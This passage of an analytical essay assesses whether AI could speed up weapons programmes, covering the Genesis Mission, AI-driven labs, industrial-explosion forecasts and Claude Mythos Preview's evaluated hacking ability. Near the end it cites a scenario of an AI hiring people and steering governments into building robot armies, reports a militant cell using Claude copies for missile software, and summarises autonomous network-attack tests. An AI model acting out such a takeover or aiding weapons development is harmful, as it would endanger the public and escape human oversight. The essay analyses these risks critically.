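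Secrecy delays the laboratory's use of new AI models, because a machine with no internet connection can't switch to a new model on the day of its release. It also reduces the computing power available for unclassified research. When Los Alamos moved Venado to the classified network, several unclassified projects lost access to it, which is one reason the laboratory wants two new machines.

### The Genesis Mission's weapons work

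In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and experimental facilities through AI. His order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Vox described it as a $320 million initiative, but *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reported that it had grown to $5 billion by July 2026. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of its projects, on subjects such as fusion energy and critical minerals. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that in October the department awarded another $159 million for second-phase projects.

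Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven of the mission's first 26 challenges as work on nuclear weapons and national security. Some are defensive, such as spotting smuggled nuclear material or tracing where it came from. Others concern the arsenal. AI would search decades of test records, some still handwritten or on film, and help design teams work more closely with the factories that build weapons.

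A later list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, contains 33 challenges from more than 15 federal agencies. One challenge is "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems", so weapons design is now an explicit aim of the programme, though one among many. Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26. Groves could settle an argument by asking which choice would produce a bomb sooner, but nobody running Genesis has such a simple test.

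Brandon Williams, who now heads NNSA, writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that Genesis will improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production. He wants the United States to be able to field new kinds of nuclear weapon quickly enough to discourage rivals from developing their own.

The programme's first public result is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a weapon would experience on its way to a target. Daniel Turner, who led Sandia's part, explained the method in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. Engineers connected an AI model to their simulation software. For example, when an engineer wanted a structure that would hold the payload in place without overheating, the AI ran simulations, compared the results and offered several options. The team then 3D-printed the vehicle,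 tested versions of it in wind tunnels, and dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet.

NNSA (2026) says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. The dates suggest a smaller gain in speed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* gives five months, from October to March, for work that normally takes about two years, which is about 4.8 times faster. The balloon drops came in May, so if the usual two years include flight tests, the gain is closer to three times.

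It is also unclear how much of the gain came from AI. Under the speed-up formula applied to the Manhattan Project, faster thinking alone could have cut the schedule from two years to five months only if thinking normally took up at least 79 percent of it. But the team also changed how it made the vehicle, printing seven pieces at once in less than a week. Sandia calls Aires Tide a concept demonstrator and does not plan to produce it. A warhead would have to meet far stricter requirements. Generous and colleagues write that even modest changes to an existing warhead typically take a decade.

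### Why the laboratory still needs experiments

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and none since. Bob Webster, Los Alamos's deputy director of weapons, told Vox that computing in the 1980s was too primitive to replace new tests, and that scientists now do calculations he could once only dream of. The laboratory checks its simulations against the results of the past tests, which are a large part of why those calculations are believable.

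A simulation is most reliable for conditions close to those of past tests. Weapons move away from those conditions as their materials age, and further away when designers introduce a new material or part, so scientists then need new measurements. At Los Alamos, they use giant X-ray machines to make high-speed films of mock weapon materials as they implode, without a nuclear explosion. Under one Genesis challenge, AI would help schedule these experiments, adjust them as they run and interpret the results.

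The Department of Energy's original list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, also includes a challenge to increase experimental capacity at nuclear research facilities. One would expect this if AI makes ideas easier to generate, because a laboratory with ten times as many plausible designs needs either more experiments or a better way to choose between them.

CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a possible way to obtain more data. AI would help design simulations, supercomputers would run them, and developers would use the output to train better AI. CSIS is too generous in counting that output as new measurements, because if the simulations share a wrong assumption about plutonium, a model trained on them will learn the same mistake, however many simulations are run.

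### The proposed AI Factory

In a November 2025 paper, Generous and colleagues propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a computing facility large enough to run very many agents on leading models, with the software and data the agents need. Nearly every part of the national laboratories would use it for its own work. The facility would also search for weapons that other countries' AI might discover, to give the government some warning. Generous and colleagues think existing habits and rules would slow this down, so they want a separate organisation inside the laboratories to try out new ways of working.

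They argue in part that AI has already far exceeded defence planners' expectations. They calculate that, at the rate of progress before AlphaFold, protein structure prediction would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable materials a year, and AI then predicted nearly 400,000, or 160 years' worth. Both results are impressive, but computers could score the answers in both fields, and a predicted material still has to be made before anyone can use it.

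An AI agent that can read every field's literature doesn't depend on introductions between researchers to connect their ideas. Generous and colleagues cite research by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans on important discoveries in materials science. These came more than 50 percent more slowly on average, and in some cases more than a decade later, when the researchers who understood the different ideas behind them were several acquaintances apart. Groves's late discovery of Abelson's enrichment process is a wartime example of this delay.

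The paper's 100,000 agents would not need an especially large site. They would fit on 2,000 chips of the kind in Colossus 2 at 50 agents per chip, or on 25,000 at four per chip, about 4 percent of that site. Chips like Venado's would run 1.4 agents each, so the same agents would need about 71,000 of them, or 28 Venados.

### When an AI attempt is worth buying

In the paper's code-breaking example, it costs perhaps a million dollars for six experts to pursue one long-shot idea, while agents generate and test a thousand candidates for a few hundred dollars. If the total is $300, each candidate costs about 30 cents.

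Suppose an AI attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, while a human idea costs C and succeeds with probability P. On average, one success costs c/p from the agents and C/P from the people. The agents are the better buy when

p/P > c/C

With c = $0.30 and C = $1 million, the right-hand side is about one in 3.3 million. If a human idea has a 1 percent chance of working, an AI attempt needs only a one in 330 million chance to match it. (Six salaries of $20,000 a month actually come to $1.44 million a year, which would lower the threshold a little further.)

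In this example, a breakthrough would cost $100 million on average by either route, so matching the human team doesn't make the search cheap. A low price also doesn't help if the agents have no chance of success.

The result changes when checking is expensive. If each idea costs k to check, whoever proposed it, the threshold becomes

(c + k)/(C + k)

| Cost of checking one idea | Lowest AI odds worth buying, relative to a human idea |
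|---|---|
| Included in the 30 cents | 1/3,300,000 |
| $100 | 1/10,000 |
| $10,000 | 1/100 |
| $1 million | 1/2 |
| $100 million | 99/100 |

If checking an idea costs $100, the agents can be wrong thousands of times more often than the experts and still compete with them. At $1 million, their ideas have to be at least half as good as the experts'. At $100 million, it hardly matters who had the idea, and a government would want the best one.

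A simulation can restore much of the agents' advantage if it rejects bad ideas before the expensive test. Suppose the simulation costs $1 per idea, never rejects a good one, and passes a fraction b of the bad ones. If the test costs k dollars, checking a bad idea costs 1 + bk dollars on average. With a $10,000 test and a simulation that passes one bad idea in a thousand, the average is $11, and the threshold falls from about 1/100 to about 1/90,000. If the simulation passes half the bad ideas, the threshold is only about 1/200. Most of the value of a weapons datacenter would therefore depend on the accuracy of its simulations, which depends on old tests and new experiments.

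An attempt at the 30-cent price would also be fairly shallow. At Epoch AI's price for Claude Opus 4.7, 30 cents would buy about 5,000 tokens of output, enough for a short explanation and some code. The Navier–Stokes proof cost about $6.5 million in tokens, several times as much as a year of the six experts' time. The money was still well spent, but it paid for long, expensive work on one problem, which isn't quite the "strip-mining" that Generous and colleagues describe.

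Even in code-breaking, checking a new method can take much longer than checking a single answer. Multiplying two factors confirms an answer at once, but a method that works on small numbers may become hopelessly slow on the large ones that protect real messages, so the agents would need to find out how its running time grows.

### How a datacenter programme would be organised

Generous and colleagues don't provide an organisation chart, but their proposal and the laboratory's current practice suggest one.

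People would still choose the programme's goals, decide which ideas deserved a real test, and answer for the consequences. Groves and Oppenheimer did this work in wartime, and agents would change it less than the work of the people under them. Williams writes that AI can support human decision-makers but never replace their expertise and accountability. If Venado's 3,600 agents needed help as often as was assumed earlier for OpenAI's agents, about 56 people could supervise them, taking the place of the group leaders who directed hundreds of wartime scientists.

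Agents would do most of the reading and proposing, as Oppenheimer's theorists once did. Instead of holding a weekly colloquium, they could consult at any hour a shared record of every attempt, including the failures that people tend not to present.

Other agents would check the proposals by running simulations. In 1943, human "computers", many of them scientists' wives, did this work, making thousands of calculations on desk machines. That autumn the physicists Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman had them race IBM punch-card machines on the same problem. According to Vox, the two sides were level for two days, then the people tired and the machines pulled ahead. The punch-card machines took over the arithmetic but left physicists to decide what to calculate next, whereas agents can now make some of those decisions too.

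*URSA* (2025), which describes a research agent developed at Los Alamos, shows how this works on a small scale. One agent drew up an initial design for a laboratory fusion experiment. Another ran the design through a simplified simulation, and researchers then told that agent ten times to find a design with a higher yield. It found nearly optimal designs faster and more reliably than a standard optimisation method. But the designs were judged only by simulation, and nobody built one. All three weapons laboratories also contributed to the *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025), a related project that NNSA helped to fund.

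The data would be a far greater asset than anything the wartime laboratory started with. Oppenheimer's staff had to plan a plutonium bomb around measurements of tiny samples, whereas their successors have the results of more than 1,000 tests. But giving AI agents access to the data is a security problem. Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive records on magnetic tapes that no network can reach. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* says the laboratory also wants to build advanced models from its weapons-test data. The wartime spy Klaus Fuchs could pass on only what he saw and remembered, but a thief who copied such a model might get much of the archive's value at once.

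Groves handled this danger by keeping groups apart, which caused the delay over Abelson's process. A datacenter programme would face the same choice. If every agent can read everything, the programme gains the connections between fields that Generous and colleagues hope for, but a single compromised agent could expose everything. CSIS adds that each company or university that joins the laboratories' AI work gives intruders another way in.

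The last part would lie outside the datacenter. Aires Tide needed a printing plant, wind tunnels and an Army test range. Turner said one of the main difficulties was getting people at all these sites to communicate and share design files. Agents might do this job well. The wartime equivalents of these sites were Oak Ridge, Hanford and the New Mexico test site, which accounted for most of the Manhattan Project's cost. Robots may take over some of the work at such sites, but for now they would employ far more people than the datacenter.

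### What a state, a company and a small group would need

| | State with a weapons laboratory | AI company | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | Usually depends on a company | Has them | Uses public services or open-weight models |
| Computing | Can buy or build it | Has it | Can rent a little |
| Secret test data | Has its own, if it has tested weapons | Only if a government shares it | None |
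| Experiments | Own sites and staff | Commercial laboratories or a government partner | Very limited |
| Main gain from AI | Faster work by existing experts | Research it can do entirely on computers | Skills it could not recruit |

OpenAI brought Los Alamos a model that the government lacked, and the laboratory provided secret data, staff who could judge the model's answers and places to test them, all of which the company lacked. DuPont similarly built and ran plants for the government in 1943, but the government's scientists then understood the central technology better than the contractor did. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational science at Los Alamos, told Vox that the laboratory is now, for the first time on a really big scale, "not in a leadership role".

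A state that has never tested a nuclear weapon would be in a weaker position than the table suggests. It could buy chips and run an open-weight model, but it would have no archive to check its simulations against. It would also gain less from AI than a state with experienced designers, who can spot mistakes that look plausible. This might not matter much for a simple bomb, since the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a design without an archive.

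A small group needs less computing and can use AI in place of staff. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report by Anthropic about an armed cell in northern Yemen with three rocket and missile projects. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers and divided the work among several copies, much as a manager would in a small engineering team. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. So people without a laboratory can already set up the basic organisation of an AI Factory. Good software doesn't give them materials or a safe place to test, and Generous and colleagues did not think, when they wrote, that AI enabled small groups to seriously threaten a nation's survival.

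### Reasons to doubt the proposal

The paper's biggest weakness is that it gives no example of AI producing a military breakthrough. It acknowledges this and argues that rivals would keep such a discovery secret. That is true, but the lack of examples is equally consistent with there being no breakthroughs. The paper also calls it "a reasonable guess" that adversaries are using agents, or soon will be, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs in military technology every week. It cites no evidence for the number, and "breakthroughs" can only mean candidate ideas, since nobody makes tens of thousands of real breakthroughs a week.

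The Navier–Stokes run, ten months after the paper, has made the paper's argument much stronger for problems whose answers can be reliably checked, but most of the weapons work at Los Alamos has no such check. Agents searching for unusual designs will tend to go outside the range that past tests cover, where simulations are least trustworthy.

Los Alamos would also benefit from the spending its researchers recommend. The laboratory's National Security AI Office helped pay for the paper, and Generous works there. Pruet directed the same office when he gave the interview *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025). He argued that the government should pay for large AI machines, as it once paid for particle accelerators, because they were so expensive that no university had the machines needed to run the latest models. In its fact sheet on a national AI initiative, Los Alamos National Laboratory also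 calls for "sustained investment" in its own capabilities and lists a government affairs adviser as the contact.

The proposal could still be right. People who run a weapons laboratory are bound to know more than outsiders about what it lacks, and Pruet doesn't sound like an uncritical enthusiast. In the same interview he said he was increasingly uncomfortable with treating AI as an arms race and thought international agreements might be the only way to manage its risks. According to the paper, preparing many new means of attack could also set off a destabilising arms race. But Los Alamos, NNSA and their contractors have supplied nearly all the public evidence about AI in American weapons work, including the evidence for the savings on Aires Tide.

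The laboratory could test the idea before anyone pays for a full-sized factory. It holds decades of secret solutions to hard technical problems. In a modern version of the Nth Country Experiment, it could give agents only the open literature, ask them to solve some of those problems on a closed machine, and have another laboratory grade the answers. The results would show how often agents succeed and how often they are confidently wrong. Both rates are assumptions in the code-breaking example.

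## Automated laboratories and robot factories

Reproducing the whole programme would require machines that can do physical work. As of 2026, AI can run thousands of simple experiments through laboratory robots if people supply the materials and repair the equipment. Robots that could build and staff a factory without people don't exist yet, and estimates of how fast they might multiply are extrapolations.

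### A protein laboratory directed by GPT-5

In an automated laboratory, machines carry out experiments under software control. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which software picks an experiment based on earlier results and turns it into instructions, machines run it, and the software analyses the data and picks the next one.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes one of the best-documented examples. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses cells' protein-making machinery without living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the amount by its brightness.

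| | What each did |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Chose the mixtures to test, interpreted the results, kept a notebook and suggested new ingredients |
| Checking software | Rejected designs that the machines could not carry out |
| Robots | Measured out ingredients, moved and incubated the samples, and read their brightness |
| People | Set the goal, wrote the robots' instructions, bought and prepared ingredients, loaded the machines and corrected inaccurate dispensing |

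In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures. The cost of a gram of protein fell to $422, 40 percent below the previous record of $698, and each litre of mixture yielded 27 percent more protein. Of the 480 trays of samples that GPT-5 designed in the main experiment, only two had a fundamental flaw. In one, a unit conversion error left out nearly every ingredient. The other was apparently the one described in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, in which GPT-5 included so many ingredients that it specified a negative amount of water. Technicians ran that experiment anyway, at a slightly larger volume.

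Michael Jewett, the Stanford bioengineer whose group held the previous record, told the magazine that the result was "a pretty big deal".

### How much of the gain came from GPT-5

People also improved the process during the project, which makes GPT-5's contribution hard to isolate. The biggest improvement came in the fourth of six rounds, according to R&D World. Just before that round, the researchers had given GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the Stanford group's paper. They had also improved two of the main ingredients, the cell extract and the DNA. But GPT-5 had proposed several of the Stanford group's money-saving ingredients before it was given the paper, so some of the progress can be credited to it.

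The extract and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the cost of the Stanford recipe. The new recipes use less of both. Smith and colleagues list the smaller amounts as standard for every reaction, which suggests that people chose them. With the old amounts and the same yield, the saving at the paper's prices would have been about 24 percent instead of 40 percent.

The $422 figure also comes from follow-up tests that people ran by hand in small tubes, where the reaction works better than in the robots' trays. Smith and colleagues compared it with the Stanford group's published results and reported no side-by-side test. When they tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, only six showed up clearly in a standard test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the results measurable but the limitations significant.

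Other critics, according to Briefly's *Automated robot 'scientists' spark debate over the future of lab work*, say such systems struggle with work that requires dexterity and may not suit experiments without a clear measure of progress. The researchers chose the protein partly because its green glow was easy to check. A programme studying how a material ages, or why a plant keeps breaking down, would seldom have such an easy measure of progress.

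OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that repeated rounds of experiment are the bottleneck in much of life science, and that laboratories like this one remove it. The project's timings only partly support that claim. GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse one set of results and propose the next experiments, and the reactions then usually ran for 20 hours, so even an infinitely fast model would have shortened the 21-hour cycle by only about 5 percent.

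Six such cycles would take less than a week, but the project took six months. Each round involved dozens of trays, and between rounds people bought ingredients and reworked the procedure. The last three rounds took only two months, so a mature laboratory would be faster, though its speed would still depend mainly on machines and supplies.

### The A-Lab's disputed discoveries

The A-Lab at Berkeley, run by the university and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes solid materials such as those used in batteries. Its robots mix and bake powders, then examine the products with X-rays, and an AI agent proposes the next round. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A jammed rack or spilled sample can still stop everything. The lab then alerts a graduate student,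 who looks through its cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. People also set the direction of the research.

In 2023 researchers at the A-Lab reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists doubted that the materials were new and that the X-ray data identified them reliably. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accepted part of this criticism in *Author Correction*. They explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They also rechecked the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, but the other four were inconclusive.

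At least nine in ten of the reported successes were therefore genuine, although that figure excludes the robots' failed attempts. The claim of discovery did not hold up, and people took more than two years to correct a record that the robots had produced in days. A programme that built a plant around one of the four doubtful results could lose far more time than the robots had saved.

A wrong command in a laboratory can also break equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Ginkgo avoided much of this risk by having its own staff write the robots' instructions and letting GPT-5 choose only the mixtures. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an AI system called AutoLabs writes the robot's instructions itself, based on a scientist's goals, and checks its own work. An expert still needs to supervise the system, according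 to Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *Inside AutoLabs*.

Automated laboratories make the earlier estimate of a 1.3-fold speed-up for the Manhattan Project more believable. That estimate counted time spent on the implosion experiments as thinking time, a simplification that would matter less if machines could run the experiments 100 times as fast. This assumption is generous, since implosion trials used explosives rather than trays of powder. Even then, the estimate would stay at about 1.3, because the rest of the schedule was spent building plants and getting them to work.

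### The argument for an industrial explosion

Some researchers expect AI to speed up physical production too. They argue that a robot factory's output can be used to build another factory, and that if AI supplies the engineering and management, production could keep doubling without waiting for more people. They call this an industrial explosion.

Much of the work on the idea comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides the process into three phases, and Forethought's essay *The industrial explosion* estimates how fast each phase could happen.

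| Phase | What does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following an AI's instructions | Output rises about tenfold within a few years |
| Autonomous replicators | Robots that build robots and factories | Doubles about once a year at first |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Tiny machines that place individual atoms | Could eventually double in days or weeks |

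Nobody has observed any of these rates. The case for the second phase depends partly on robots being cheap to make. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* notes that a humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

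That calculation assumes that the robot works as fast as a person and never stops. A robot working at half a person's speed for 60 hours a week would take 33 weeks to pay for itself, which would still be an excellent investment. A short payback time means that the owner could soon afford a second robot, but somebody must also have the capacity to make it.

The case for faster and faster doubling relies on Wright's law, an observed tendency for the cost of a product to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Forethought's researchers apply the same pattern to the time that robots need to reproduce themselves. If the first doubling takes T years and each later one is shorter by a fraction d, then n doublings take

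T × (1 − (1 − d)^n)/d

With T = 1 and d = 0.2, the doubling time falls to about a week after 18 doublings. Those doublings take just under five years and multiply the number of robots by about 260,000, so 50,000 robots become 13 billion.

A modest change in the assumed learning rate, d, determines whether weekly doubling is a few years away or impossible by this route. If each doubling is only 10 percent shorter than the last, reaching a weekly rate takes 38 doublings and nearly ten years. The number of robots would have to grow about 270 billion-fold, and the world would run out of metal long before that.

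*The industrial explosion* bases its estimate for the third phase partly on biology, since some living things copy themselves within days or weeks. Biology is a weak guide to industry, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Bacteria double quickly in a broth of ready-made nutrients, whereas a robot factory needs refined metals, computer chips and electricity. One reader complained that the estimate was too slow because a superintelligence could surely improve on evolution, and that may be right. The analogy shows that physics permits fast copying but gives little idea of how long it would take to invent machines that can do it.

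Davidson and MacAskill nevertheless think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that software research can run short of chips, while a growing industrial base can make more of whatever it lacks.

### What would slow the robots down

A robot economy can double only if all its essential inputs do. Suppose assembly plants double every year but the factories that make precision bearings double every five years. After five years, the plants could assemble 32 times as many robots, but there would be enough bearings for only twice as many. Engineers could find a substitute for the bearings, but the next scarce part would then limit growth.

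The difficult inputs include some of the slowest things people build. Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, have to be more accurate than the parts they make, and only specialised factories can produce good ones. New factories also need more power stations and transmission lines to supply electricity, and more mines to supply metal. Davidson and MacAskill themselves list natural resources as a limit. Lin (2026), in *Humanoid robots near mass production as suppliers face precision, ramp-up test*, identifies precision and the speed of expansion as the problems that parts suppliers already face while the industry is still tiny.

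A finished plant also needs commissioning, when engineers start it up and find its faults. Some faults appear only when the equipment runs, as happened at wartime Oak Ridge. AI could diagnose these faults faster, and robots could repair them at night and on holidays, but only after the equipment had been switched on.

Automated laboratories take years to build. The US Department of Energy is paying Ginkgo to build one with 97 robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and Scientific American reports that it should be operating by 2030. A crash programme would probably go faster, since this public project has no wartime urgency. But Ginkgo is a specialist assembling equipment it already makes, which is much easier than designing an industry that can copy itself.

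These objections don't rule out an industrial explosion. Existing factories make machine tools, motors and chips, so the first robots would not have to build an industrial base from nothing. The objections mainly affect the early years, which matter most to somebody who wants a weapon soon, because robots would still depend on an economy growing at an ordinary pace.

If thinking made up a quarter of the Manhattan Project's 31-month schedule, AI did that thinking 100 times as fast, and robots halved the time needed to build and start up plants, the project would take about 12 months. But a government that had to wait three years for the robots would finish later than one that hired builders today.

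### Robots in 2026

Makers shipped an estimated 16,500 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, about 4.5 times as many as a year earlier, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). Nearly all came from China. At that rate, makers would produce about as many robots in two years as the Manhattan Project had workers at its peak. There could soon be enough robots, but their abilities lag well behind their numbers.

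BMW has tried a humanoid robot made by Figure AI at its plant in South Carolina, where it takes parts out of containers, puts them on a trolley and moves the trolley. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, as saying that such robots are still slower than people but improving quickly. Mercedes is also testing humanoids for sorting and handling parts, which, like the BMW tasks, are among the simplest jobs in a car factory.

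Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots in Chinese garment factories whose work includes separating two pieces of fabric. They must use enough force to grip the cloth without distorting it.

At a centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, trainers wearing headsets produce training data by guiding some of its 100 or so humanoid robots through jobs such as sorting crates and making coffee. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), based on a Reuters visit in April, reports that a novice trainer might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced one might get one in 50. These figures measure how hard it is to collect good examples, not how often trained robots fail at work. That difficulty helps explain why robots learn more slowly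 than language models, which could be trained on text already on the internet.

Half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters that Chinese robots have excellent hardware but too little intelligence for general work, and struggle whenever a task departs from the routine. Tang Wenbin, who runs a robotics company, called much of what people see "dancing disguised as working".

This mildly supports the claim that AI could reproduce the whole programme. If intelligence is what robots lack, progress in AI might supply it, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated that progress. The robot hardware already exists, and new software can improve every robot already sold. But AI has advanced fastest on tasks it could practise on a computer and whose results were easily checked. A robot has to practise on real cloth and crates, or in a simulation accurate enough to replace them.

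Humanoids may also be the wrong machines to judge by. Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that they can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. A government could design a new plant around such machines and need few operators. Building the plant would be harder to automate, because a construction site changes every day and much of the work isn't routine.

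### Hiring people and using existing factories

The easiest answer to all these objections is that an AI doesn't need robots. Shulman told Patel that an AI with money could hire people online to do physical work. In a slower version of his scenario, rival governments afraid of falling behind would build robot factories and automated armies of their own accord, believing that the AI running them was under control.

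Part of this is already commercially available. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened its laboratory to outside customers, from $39 a run, so a researcher anywhere can buy an experiment without owning any equipment. An AI agent acting for a company could presumably place the same order. In Forethought's first phase, AI would direct physical work across the whole economy, giving workers the expert instructions they need.

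A datacenter could supply enough supervisors. Even at the low estimate of half a million agents, Colossus 2 would provide four for every person on the Manhattan Project's peak payroll. It is less certain that workers would do much better under their supervision. In the biology laboratory trial, the mid-2025 models gave novices no clear advantage on the core tasks. A current model watching through a camera might teach much better, but no comparable trial has tested one.

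Hired contractors can also refuse orders, and laboratories can restrict what their machines do, as Ginkgo did when its software rejected invalid designs. Libya found that money doesn't quickly produce skilled people. Existing factories can make many ordinary parts, but few plants can produce fissile material, and governments control them closely.

The larger difficulty is that a programme that relies on hired workers would not take place inside a single datacenter. If an AI designs the programme and 100,000 people in a dozen places build it, the datacenter is its headquarters, as Groves's office was for the Manhattan Project. It is far more plausible that an AI in one building could direct such a programme than that the building could contain it. Directing it from one building would also be much less novel, because governments have long run large projects from small offices.

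This version of the claim also makes owning the factories more important than owning the datacenter. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to build the most advanced AI but win the race to industrial dominance, because such regimes may have structural advantages in expanding industry quickly. A country with a lot of industry and a slightly worse model could then outproduce one with the best datacenter.

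## Hacking and submarine detection as military advances that need no bomb factory

A datacenter's owner could in principle gain military power from better hacking or from a way to find submarines, since neither needs fissile material. Hacking better supports the claim that AI could produce a military advance with little industry, because AI can write, test and copy the finished weapon on computers. Finding submarines could upset the military balance more, because several countries rely on hidden submarines to deter a nuclear attack, but a navy would have to build and deploy a lot of equipment before it could find them.

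### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

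Anthropic said it held the model back because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop misuse, and because it expected similar abilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to repair important software first. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million of free use. In June it extended access to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

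The security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic's account alone is therefore not enough to establish how good the model is.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

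Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At the price Anthropic set for its partners, that would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how much the model read and how much it wrote. With three in ten attempts succeeding, a complete attack would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. A human expert paid $200 an hour would cost $4,000, so the model was not obviously cheaper, but a government could quickly run thousands of copies of it.

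The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, which presumably include most military targets.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

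An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the two skills separately, using all the public evidence available in June.

There is strong evidence that AI models have become better at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported that a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, seemed just as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI thinks some people underrated Mythos because they had seen results from an earlier version or from tests on which both models scored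 close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on finding them rose sharply too, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software on which the maintainers had already used several AI tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, but said it had found no entirely new kind of flaw.

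Mythos Preview's clearest practical advantage in the search was that it raised fewer false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at exploiting flaws, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real. The model can therefore check its own findings easily, which saves people some of that work.

### Whether this is a wonder weapon

Software is attractive as a weapon because copies cost almost nothing, they reach targets anywhere within seconds, and one flaw in a popular program exposes every machine that runs it. Mitre told the Senate that advanced AI might enable a "splendid first cyber strike", which would be a wonder weapon in RAND's sense of a sudden, decisive advantage.

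Mythos Preview did not provide a lasting advantage in hacking. By the following month, a rival company had a model of similar strength, and Anthropic was helping to repair the flaws. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag six to seven months behind in hacking. If that lag also applies to Mythos Preview, anybody could have had an equivalent by about November.

CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos*, a sceptical article from a Washington think tank, also argues that the major intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years. If so, those abilities did not give any of them a decisive advantage, and AI would matter mostly by making such attacks cheaper and available to more people. One tester told Insurance Journal (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026) that Mythos needs less detailed instructions than earlier models did.

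A government that kept a better model secret might get closer to a decisive strike, but it would have to overcome the short life of each flaw. Suppose an attacker must break into ten systems at the same moment and holds one secret flaw for each. If a flaw lasts a year on average before somebody fixes it, the chance that all ten still work after t years is

e^(−10t)

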